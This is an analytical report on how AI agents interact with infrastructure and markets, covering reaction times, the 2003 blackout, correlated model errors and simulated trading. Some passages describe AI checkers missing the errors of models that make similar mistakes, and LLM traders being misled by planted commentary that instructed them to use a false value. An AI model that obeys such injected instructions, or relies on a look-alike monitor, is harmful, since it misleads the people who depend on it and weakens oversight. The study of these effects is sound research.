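Infrastructure depends on reactions that take anywhere from less than a millionth of a second to more than an hour. Two investigations of the August 2003 blackout give figures for the electricity grid: the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* and *August 14, 2003, Blackout* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids. The trading figures in the table are from 2012, so current equipment may well be faster. The figures for relays and AI agents are rough estimates because the times vary with the settings and the task.

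| Node | Reaction time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm on a dedicated chip | 740 nanoseconds to prepare a trade | Johnson and colleagues |
| Stock exchange computer | Under 90 microseconds on average to respond to an order, by the exchange's own claim | Golub and colleagues |
| Protection relay | A fraction of a second for a short circuit, longer for an overload | Rough estimate |
| Person who expects a signal | About 1 second to notice it and act | Johnson and colleagues |
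| Grid frequency control from a control centre | At least seconds, since new data arrive every 2 to 4 seconds | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
| AI agent | Seconds for a short answer, minutes for a task with several steps | Rough estimate |
| Software that estimates the state of the grid | A new estimate every 5 minutes in normal use | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
| Grid operators facing an unfamiliar fault | More than 90 minutes to suspect that their alarms had failed | NERC |

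### Where AI agents add speed

AI agents are slow by the standards of this table. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, and an agent may then call a tool, read the result and generate more text. The solver and check in Rojas and colleagues' hybrid design add further steps. A relay has to disconnect a short circuit long before an agent could generate one sentence. Agents will therefore not speed up the fastest layers of a grid or stock market by taking over their decisions, and learned controllers, as noted earlier, would add little speed there.

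Agents can speed up decisions that used to take people minutes or hours, such as choosing reserves or planning repairs. Thapa and colleagues warn that advanced AI brings "machine-speed decision cycles" into systems designed for the pace of human decisions. That fairly describes the change for a control room, but "machine speed" covers both relays, which were already fast, and agents that need a minute, whose speed is new.

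If owners of batteries or factories take ten minutes to respond to a price, the combined gain must stay below about 0.0026 per second, according to the equation. If agents cut the delay to one minute, the limit rises tenfold to 0.026, and the network becomes more stable as long as the gain rises less than tenfold. A tenfold rise is conceivable, because people ignore small price changes and many owners never look at the price, whereas an agent can respond to every change on behalf of every owner. Network operators could estimate the change in gain by measuring how much demand shifts in response to a given price change, before and after customers adopt agents.

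A slow agent can also destabilise a fast control loop when added as an extra check. For example, a loop with a gain of 0.5 per second and a delay of one second is comfortably stable. If an agent takes ten seconds to review each correction, the delay grows to eleven seconds and *K* × *d* rises from 0.5 to 5.5, far beyond the limit, even though each correction may be better considered.

An agent can also affect the fastest layers indirectly. An agent like EPRI's Raphson might take minutes to choose relay settings, but if engineers adopted them, the relays would act on them in a fraction of a second. A trading firm could use an agent to write the program that places its orders. In both cases the agent changes the gain of the fast layer without taking part in its reactions. Engineers who consider only an agent's response time will miss this effect.

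### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how slow human operators and a fast physical grid can fail together. It affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). No AI system was involved. Operators had time to act for much of the afternoon, but they did not know they needed to.

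The trouble started when two groups of people each lost a view of the grid. MISO, which coordinated reliability in the region, normally ran a program every five minutes to estimate the state of the grid. At about 12:15 the program produced a poor result because it still showed a disconnected line as working. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule and fixed the fault, but forgot to switch the schedule back on and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but the program then failed to reach a solution because it had the wrong status for a second line.

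Meanwhile, at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, the alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. The operators got no warning because the company had no way to alert them that the software had failed. Computer staff received automatic messages about failing servers, and by 14:54 both the main server and its backup were down. The staff restarted the system without testing whether the alarms worked or telling the operators that anything was wrong.

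At 15:05 a major line touched a tree and disconnected. FirstEnergy's part of the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but nobody there had calculated this, and the operators didn't know they had lost the line. Two more major lines then failed in the same way. NERC attributed all three failures to the company's neglect of the trees under its lines, and considered it extremely unlikely that they would have failed within 30 minutes of one another by chance.

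At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis–Star power line disconnected. NERC concluded that from then on the installed equipment had little or no chance of stopping the cascade. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that the blackout spread within seven minutes from the Akron area across much of the northeastern United States and into Canada, and that 263 power plants shut down.

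The operators had about an hour between the first tree contact on their own lines and the point when the cascade could no longer be stopped. Disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron might have contained the problem. The rest of their control system still collected mostly valid data, and NERC found that they could have seen the first lost line on their displays had they known to look, but nothing prompted them to. The cascade then spread as fast as the protective equipment operated, which was too fast for anyone to respond.

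A fixed-rule program that checked every few minutes whether the alarms were working would have been enough to prevent this, without better AI. An AI assistant at MISO would have made the same mistake as the older software if it had relied on the same wrong line statuses. An assistant that summarised alarms for operators would also add another component that could fail without their noticing, because they could take a lack of alerts to mean that the grid was fine.

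### How people take back control

The 2003 investigations also provide unusually detailed evidence about people who depend on automation. FirstEnergy's operators would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in the time it took them to suspect a fault, but they took the silence as a sign that the grid was healthy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that they even used their outdated information to discount other people's reports of growing problems. At 14:32, for instance, a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy had no record of the disconnection.

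In a shorter episode at MISO, a wrong statement delayed an engineer by about 20 minutes, a third of the remaining hour. At 15:09 the engineer suggested that a line was out of service and was confusing the software. An operator replied, mistakenly, that the line was working, and the engineer kept trying to get a solution on that assumption. The operator then telephoned a neighbouring organisation, an independent source, and learned that the line had been out since 14:02.

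These times are much longer than the one second in the table because a person in a reaction test is alert, knows what the signal means and has only one thing to do. An operator who takes over from automation has to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. In Ohio, the operators spent most of the available time on the first step.

Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI in infrastructure partly by the time between detecting a fault and containing it. This measure would have missed most of the delay in the 2003 blackout, because it starts only when somebody notices the fault. Measuring from when the fault occurs would be safer. A person could have approved an AI's actions within the hour available in Ohio, but not within seven minutes in the middle of a cascade or 413 milliseconds in a stock market.

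This evidence does not establish how often people accept wrong advice from an AI system. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a threat to human control, but their example is hypothetical, and the 2003 events in Ohio are a single case. People can also ignore good advice, as Swissgrid's operators may have done with the Optimizer. A utility could measure both errors in its training simulator by mixing correct and incorrect recommendations, varying the time available, and recording which recommendations operators accept and how long they take to recover from a bad one. In some exercises, the assistant should fail without warning, as the alarms did in 2003.

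## When many AI systems behave alike

The batteries that destabilised the grid in the earlier example all had the same gain and delay, so they overshot together. This is correlated behaviour, meaning actions or errors that coincide across nodes more often than if the nodes were independent. Suppose 100 battery owners each use an AI system to forecast the evening's electricity price. If some forecasts are too high and others too low, the owners' mistakes largely cancel. If every forecast is too low, all the owners sell in the afternoon and their batteries are empty when the city needs them. No battery made another fail, so this isn't a cascade, though it could start one.

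### Where the similarity comes from

The simplest reason AI systems with different owners behave alike is that the owners use the same model. Researchers call this a monoculture, and they also use the term for models with a common origin. A weakness in a shared model is present wherever the model runs, which also makes the model attractive to attackers.

Separately trained models can still make the same mistakes if their training data overlap. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study mathematically what happens when several programs learn from one dataset, and they separate two causes of joint failure. Sometimes the fault lies in the random choices that a program makes during training, and training it again with fresh choices can help. Sometimes the data themselves are unrepresentative, and then only more data will help. In their extreme case, the dataset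 has no example at all of some rare situation. If a certain kind of ice storm occurs on one day in 1,000, a record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing none, and every forecaster that learns from that record will be unprepared for the same storm. Tripling the record cuts the chance to 5%. (This treats days as independent. Storms cluster, so the real chance of a gap is higher.)

Similar objectives also make AI systems behave alike, even when none of them makes an error. Two companies may train on different data, but if both reward their programs for daily profit, both programs will learn to charge batteries in the hour when electricity is cheapest.

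Shared live inputs can also make systems fail together. A hundred different models that read the same faulty weather forecast may all go wrong on the same evening. Less obvious shared inputs can matter too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together. He found no detectable links between questions when the model drew each answer independently. Links appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali studied these links within a single model, so they are only indirect evidence about many systems, but they suggest that companies that copy a supplier's standard prompt may acquire some of the same errors.

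If a supplier updates its model overnight, all its customers' systems change their behaviour on the same morning, even if they differ in other ways, such as the data they use.

Finally, nodes may copy one another, which economists call herding when traders do it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish "monoculture collapse", where agents on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, from "conformity bias", where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Copying requires links between agents, so an engineer can test for it by running each agent alone. If the agents still make the same errors, the cause is a shared model, shared data or a shared input. If the errors diverge, the agents were probably copying.

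### The variance floor

To measure the harm from similarity, suppose *N* systems estimate the same quantity, and let *eᵢ* be the error of system *i*. Assume that each system's errors average zero over many occasions, that all the systems have the same error variance *s*² (the average squared error), and that any two systems' errors have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing one error does not help to predict the other, and if *r* is 1, the errors are identical.

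The average error is (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e_N*)/*N*. To find its variance, add up *N* variances of *s*² and the covariance *r s*² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, then divide by *N*²:

Var = [*N s*² + *N*(*N* − 1) *r s*²]/*N*² = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r s*².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows. The second, called the variance floor, does not depend on *N*, so this part of the average's error remains however many systems we add.

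With *N* = 100, *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the variance is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307. Three independent systems would have a variance of 0.333, so 100 correlated systems average out error about as well as three independent ones. Ten correlated systems bring the variance down to 0.37, and a million would only bring it to 0.30. In general, *N* correlated systems average out error as well as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts demand by averaging seven models, which would be equivalent to 2.5 independent models at a correlation of 0.3 and only 1.2 at a correlation of 0.8.

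A grid has to balance the total error of its nodes, not the average, and correlation has a larger effect on the total. If each of the 100 battery owners is typically off by 1 megawatt, independent errors typically total 10 megawatts, while errors with a correlation of 0.3 total 55. With 400 owners, the totals are 20 and about 220 megawatts. If reserves grew only as fast as independent errors do, they would soon be far too small as more owners joined.

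The formula assumes that errors average zero, so it leaves out any constant bias that all the systems share, which averaging cannot reduce. The floor is *r* times *s*², so a better model can lower the floor even if it raises the correlation. For example, if a new model raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 but cuts the variance, *s*², from 1 to 0.4, the floor falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

### Failures with a common cause

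When the danger is that everything fails at once, reliability engineers calculate the chance of simultaneous failure rather than an average. Suppose ten nodes are each out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But if a tenth of each node's downtime comes from a cause that strikes all ten together, such as a bad update, all ten are down together about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

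Adding an eleventh node of the same kind would not reduce those nine hours. Making each node more reliable would reduce them only if it also reduced the shared cause. The correlation between any two nodes in this example is only about 0.1, which might look harmless.

Operators would not be able to detect the problem from records of ordinary failures either. The chance that at least one node is down at any moment is 9.6% if the nodes are independent and 8.7% if they share a tenth of their failures. The second figure is lower because the shared failures overlap. An operator who counted the days with at least one fault would therefore find slightly fewer in the more dangerous network.

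A common-cause failure can also start a cascade, like the simultaneous loss of two of the ten power lines in the earlier example. The two versions of the ten-node calculation have the same average number of failures but differ in how many happen at once.

### How often different systems make the same mistake

Engineers tried to make errors independent long before today's AI. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed having separate teams write the same program, expecting this to make identical faults much rarer. The versions would run side by side and outvote a faulty one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. Each version was extremely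 reliable, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability calculations for such systems must allow for coinciding failures, not that separate versions are useless.

AI companies are in a similar position to those programmers, since they work separately but draw on much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. In the larger set of models, the two wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared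 with 13% if the models had chosen among wrong answers at random. In the smaller set, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. These rates are not correlations, so we cannot put them into the variance formula.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. When one wrong answer is nearly right, good models that miss the correct answer will tend to choose it, and Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

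They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The effect of sharing a company depended on the data. In the larger set of models, a shared company raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base design raised it by 7.6, both bigger effects than a typical step up in both models' accuracy. In the smaller set, a shared company added only 2.2 points and accuracy mattered far more. In a third test, in which 20 models scored job applications, the company had no statistically significant effect. Buying from different companies therefore seems to help a little. Company names can also be misleading. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

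Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a stricter measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

using the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. The score is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their mistakes coincide. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher scores. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. They used only multiple-choice tests for this comparison, and neither their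 study nor that of Kim and colleagues covers the leading models of 2026.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation that does fit the variance formula by asking small models to estimate unknown quantities. The errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. The correlation was 0.91 for answers from the same model, which makes 30 of them worth 1.1. Mixing models was therefore only slightly better than asking one model repeatedly. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. Mistakes in the answer key could produce such a pattern, but removing the suspect questions changed the results little.

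*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a still higher figure, but it deserves less weight. The paper compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for people. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1, and subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlate even if the forecasters have nothing in common. If two people picked unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for questions of which half turned out "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is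 better evidence of a shared fault.

Spiro also tested whether people had started to copy the models. Predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after the release of ChatGPT, but their movement towards the true outcome explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so the question remains open.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a much smaller comparison, tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again, a sign of confidence. The matches were too few to be statistically significant, but they illustrate why an operator shouldn't treat agreement between two confident systems as proof that they are right.

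Similar behaviour matters most where one AI system checks another. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct solution. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Suppose an AI planner proposes an unsafe switching action in 5% of cases. A checker that misses one in ten of these would let an unsafe action through in 0.5% of all cases. If it shares the planner's blind spots and misses six in ten, that rises to 3%, and testing the checker on a different model's mistakes would not reveal the problem.

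None of these studies used a task from infrastructure. A system that forecasts electricity demand can learn each day from what demand actually was. This feedback may make forecasters' errors less alike than the models' errors on exam questions, or it may push all the forecasters towards the same best guess. Utilities could find out which by comparing the errors in the forecasts they already keep.

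### More capable models in a simulated market

The studies so far measure answers that do not affect one another, but in a market each trade changes the price the next trader responds to. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) study language models in this setting and argue that improving the individual models can make the whole system worse.

Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market, which varied in the gap between the price and the asset's fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they averaged five answers per description and fitted a straight line relating its trades to the gap. The line represents the corrective part of the model's behaviour, which pushes the price towards fair value. The residuals, the differences between the model's averaged trades and the line,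 represent the non-corrective part. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals of each of the 21 pairs of models.

The correlation rose with the models' general capability, whether measured by exam questions or by people's votes on chatbot answers. Capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs of models with the first measure and about 48% with the second, but sharing a provider was not a significant predictor with either. The variance floor for the models was 0.010, roughly half the variance of 0.021 for a single model. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so even a very large number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones.

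The finding about providers is weak. The study lists capability scores for eight models, two from each of four companies, but describes the experiment as having seven. Any seven of the eight include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The finding about capability has a related problem, because its 21 pairs are not independent observations. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six results, and the usual significance test will overstate the certainty.

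The non-corrective part is also not necessarily a mistake. If two models both react sensibly to a price trend, the straight line leaves that reaction unexplained, so it counts as correlated behaviour. A weaker model that answers erratically will also correlate less with the other models. In Ross and colleagues' formula, the floor depends on both correlation and variance, but the regression tests only whether correlation rises with capability, so it does not establish that the floor rises.

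In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues put AI traders into a simulated market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's fair value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The AI traders saw a noisy signal of this value. The other participants were a market maker, which quoted prices, and "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. All the AI traders in a run used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers ran each set-up five times.

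Prices followed the fair value more closely as AI traders replaced noise traders. With AI traders alone, the average distance between price and fair value was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. This order matched the models' gain, which is how strongly each traded on a given gap between price and fair value. Having many identical traders helped here because their shared signal was roughly right, so they all pushed the price in the correct direction. Ross and colleagues add that AI participation improved prices on average but amplified peak instability.

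In the third experiment, every AI trader also received eight comments in each round. In one version the comments were mixed and harmless, and the AI traders still did better than noise traders. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told the traders to use the lower figure. The gap between price and fair value then grew with the share of AI traders, and in a market of only AI traders it was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Every trade moved the price towards fair value when the comments were harmless, but only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

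This is good evidence that a shared false input can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. But the test was extreme. The commentary was unanimous, never stopped and included an instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the models followed text in their input. The experiment covered one asset, with three runs per set-up. Real traders can also compare sources, and some would profit by betting against an obvious error.

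The link from better models to riskier markets remains untested. Ross and colleagues used a single AI model in each simulated market, so they never compared a market of similar models with a market of dissimilar ones. They do explain why mixing models might not have helped. In their account, correlated behaviour comes partly from the model family and partly from the traders' common situation, and using different providers can reduce only the first part. Even without any commentary, their traders began with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of money or stock at similar moments. Battery owners can face the same problem, because their batteries may all be full after a sunny afternoon, and different software won't let a full battery absorb more power.

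### The argument against monoculture

It is widely accepted that a shared algorithm can fail everywhere it is used when conditions suddenly change. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue, more surprisingly, that it can also do harm under normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaced.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

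A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Two firms are hiring from a pool of thousands of ordinary candidates and one outstanding one. Each firm's recruiters rank her first half the time, independently of the other firm's, while the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Any ranking that does not put her first puts her too far down to be hired. If both firms rely on recruiters, the chance that one of them hires her is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If both use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so the chance is only 70%.

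Neither firm has a reason to return to its own recruiters, because when its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 35% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and a 32.5% chance with its recruiters. Each firm chooses sensibly, but both end up worse off than before. In this example, that happens only in a narrow range, when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Above that range, the algorithm is better for everyone, and below it, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do better to keep its recruiters.

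The same reasoning could apply to two crews searching for one faulty component in a large grid. If both follow the same ranked list, the second crew adds little when the list is wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the best-known argument against monoculture. The paper mainly discusses hiring and considers three groups of objections, about exclusion, people's agency and information. These do not include simultaneous breakdown, the chief worry in infrastructure.

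According to the exclusion objection, if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will find no job anywhere. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of shared rejection when they simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting an interview is not the same as getting a job. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people will be left without work whichever algorithms the firms use.

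That reply doesn't apply to infrastructure, because the number of failures there isn't fixed and the harm depends on how many happen at the same time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model treats recruiters' errors as independent, but people also share biases. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Grid operators similarly learn from the same manuals and use the same procedures. Anyone assessing whether AI caused correlated behaviour in a control room should first measure how alike the operators' decisions were without it.

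Hedden and Raghavan then argue that market forces give firms a reason to seek independent information, because a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks will profit. They cite a result that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare there.

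This argument has some force for trading firms, which can profit from others' mistakes, but it is weaker for electricity. A battery owner earns money from accurate forecasts on ordinary evenings and pays only a small part of the cost of a blackout. The owner therefore has little reason to buy a forecast that is slightly worse most of the time but fails on different days from other owners' forecasts. A transmission operator usually has no competitor. A shared error may also take months to lose firms money in a market, whereas the 2003 blackout spread in seven minutes.

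Their reply about information is more useful. They suggest combining the algorithms and giving every firm the average, instead of letting each firm use a different one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared this combined ranking hired the best people, firms with separate rankings came close behind, and firms that shared a single ordinary ranking did worst. Infrastructure operators already combine forecasts in this way. But the simulated rankings had independent errors. If the errors were correlated, some error would remain however many rankings were averaged. And if every utility got the combined forecast from one supplier, a fault in the supplier's software would reach all of them, even though the forecast's average error might be small.

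Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation supports considering accuracy as well as diversity when choosing language models. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. Employers did worst when they all used the same model.

A single algorithm is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan note that investigators can trace a biased outcome to one shared ranking more easily than to the interaction of many separate ones. In infrastructure, engineers who find a fault in a shared algorithm can correct it everywhere with one update, but a bad update will spread just as widely.

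Perhaps the most compelling objection, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, is that if everyone follows the same advice, nobody finds out whether the alternative would have been better. They simulated people who repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an unlucky early run could make them all abandon the better option for good. When separate groups kept separate records, at least one group was more likely to keep trying it, and society as a whole identified the better option more often. For infrastructure, this supports letting utilities try different maintenance schedules and compare the results. It is a weaker reason to vary emergency procedures, because operators can test those in a simulator without risking a blackout.

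## Automated trading and market crashes

When many owners sell an asset at once, its price falls, and the lower price can force them to sell more. This is an example of price feedback, in which buyers and sellers respond to a price and their responses change it. Price feedback can turn correlated behaviour into a cascade, and it caused trouble in markets long before modern AI.

### The selling loop

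Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of shares. Its risk limit allows it to hold $3 of shares for every $1 of its own money. If prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth $297 million. The fund still owes $200 million, so its own money has shrunk to $97 million, and the limit now allows only $291 million of shares. The fund has to sell $6 million of shares, or about 2% of its holding.

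If many funds follow the same rule, their combined sales push the price down further. If selling 2% of their holdings lowers the price by another 0.5%, they then have to sell a further 1%, which lowers the price by 0.25%, and so on. The total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2%, twice the original 1% fall. This is the sum from the branching model, with 0.5 in place of *m*. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calls the 0.5 the loop gain. It combines how much the funds sell after a given fall with how far a given sale moves the price.

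The second part depends on the buyers. When prices move suddenly, people who would normally buy may hold off because they suspect that the sellers know something or because they have reached their risk limits. If the same 2% sale then lowers the price by 0.9%, the total fall is 10%, even though the funds follow the same rule as before. If the sale lowers the price by 1% or more, the successive falls add up without limit, and the decline ends only when something else changes, such as new buyers arriving, the sellers running out of shares or the exchange halting trading.

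This arithmetic assumes that every extra dollar of sales moves the price by the same amount. In many markets, the effect of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far. Kohli points out that the loop then weakens as sales grow, though rising volatility strengthens it again.

Formulas of this kind were already common in October 1987, when stock markets crashed. To limit losses, institutions used "portfolio insurance", which sold shares as prices fell. Kohli cites estimates that such formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares and that a handful of institutions did a large part of the selling.

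### The losses of August 2007

In August 2007, the loop affected a group of funds that used mathematical models to choose shares. The funds held similar positions and reduced them at the same time, according to work by Khandani and Lo that Kohli cites.

One fund's sales can hurt other funds with similar holdings. Suppose each fund owns the shares that its model ranks as cheap and bets against those it ranks as expensive. A fund that needs to shrink has to sell the first group and buy back the second. This lowers the price of what similar funds own and raises the price of what they have bet against, so they lose on both. Their risk limits may then force them to shrink too. The losses spread through prices alone, so this can happen even if the funds don't know about each other. Because the purchases offset the sales, an index of the whole market may barely move, and a regulator who watched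 only the index could miss the problem.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites Khandani and Lo's work as evidence that strategies run by algorithms move together more than those run by people. But human stock-pickers with the same holdings, debts and risk limits would have faced the same loop.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Neither the losses of 2007 nor the Flash Crash of 2010 involved modern AI. The automated program at the centre of the Flash Crash followed a very short, fixed rule.

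The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published their final findings on 30 September 2010. In *Crash Cart*, his statement on those findings, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says markets were nervous all day because of worsening economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

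One firm began selling E-mini futures at 2:32 p.m. and placed no buy orders between then and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, which covers the regulators' preliminary report. The value of these futures follows an index of 500 large American companies. The times fit the final report's account, in which a single program sold 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion, within 20 minutes. Chilton adds that traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other venues within minutes. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell nearly 1,000 points and then recovered.

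According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. To sell 75,000 contracts at that rate in 20 minutes, it needed a total volume of about 830,000, or 42,000 a minute. The rule is weak because it uses volume as a sign of willing buyers, but volume also rises when other programs buy the contracts and quickly resell them to one another. If volume doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 7,200 a minute instead of 3,600, however far the price had fallen.

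People still disagree about how much blame belongs to this one sale. WatersTechnology reports the regulators' conclusion that it triggered the crash, whereas Chilton read the same findings as showing "no one culprit". The two readings are compatible, because the sale started the fall and the shortage of buyers determined how far prices fell. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, one part of the final report covers the sources of the selling pressure and another covers how key participants withdrew from the market. There was also anecdotal evidence that some firms switched off their buying programs because they expected exchanges to cancel trades made at extreme prices but did not know which prices would count as extreme. Other research cited by Meng and Chen documents how algorithms amplified the fall.

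How much the market conditions and the size of the order each contributed will probably stay uncertain, because no one can rerun the afternoon with a calmer market or a smaller order. The harm did not depend on extreme speed. The jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted lasted less than 1.5 seconds, but this sale went on for nearly 20 minutes, long enough for someone at the firm to stop it. A rule that slowed the selling when the price dropped sharply would have served the same purpose without human intervention.

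### AI investors and a run on a fund

Modern AI could affect the loop by changing when investors decide to sell. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this with a simulated investment fund that can suffer something like a bank run.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must decide whether to withdraw now or stay. Each investor who withdraws receives 1, but the fund has to sell assets in a hurry to raise the money, so each withdrawal uses up 1.25 of its assets. The remaining assets are then multiplied by 2*θ*, where *θ* is at most 1 and represents the strength of the economy, and shared among the investors who stayed.

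If nobody withdraws, staying pays 2*θ*, which beats withdrawing when *θ* is above 0.5. If the other 29 all withdraw, they take 36.25 of the assets and leave 13.75 for 21 investors, or about 0.65 each. Staying then pays only 1.31*θ*, which beats withdrawing when *θ* is above about 0.76. So everyone should withdraw when *θ* is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.76. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, and a run can happen simply because each investor fears one.

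Anand and colleagues used two kinds of AI to play the 30 investors. The first was Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program estimates what staying and withdrawing would earn at each level of *θ*, usually picks the option with the higher estimate, and sometimes picks one at random. The programs trained for 500,000 rounds. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a written description of the game and reasoned about it. The researchers queried it separately for each of the 30 investors.

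The Q-learning programs and the language models both chose correctly when the economy was clearly weak or clearly strong. At intermediate levels, the Q-learning programs all switched from withdrawing to staying when *θ* reached about 0.56, while some language models withdrew and others stayed.

The researchers then added the risk that the fund would default. The fund had previously multiplied the assets by 2*θ* for certain, but now it doubled them with probability *θ* and otherwise lost everything. The average payoff was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before, and the language models did. The Q-learning programs came to withdraw even when the economy was strong, and staying was stable only when *θ* was 1, which made default impossible.

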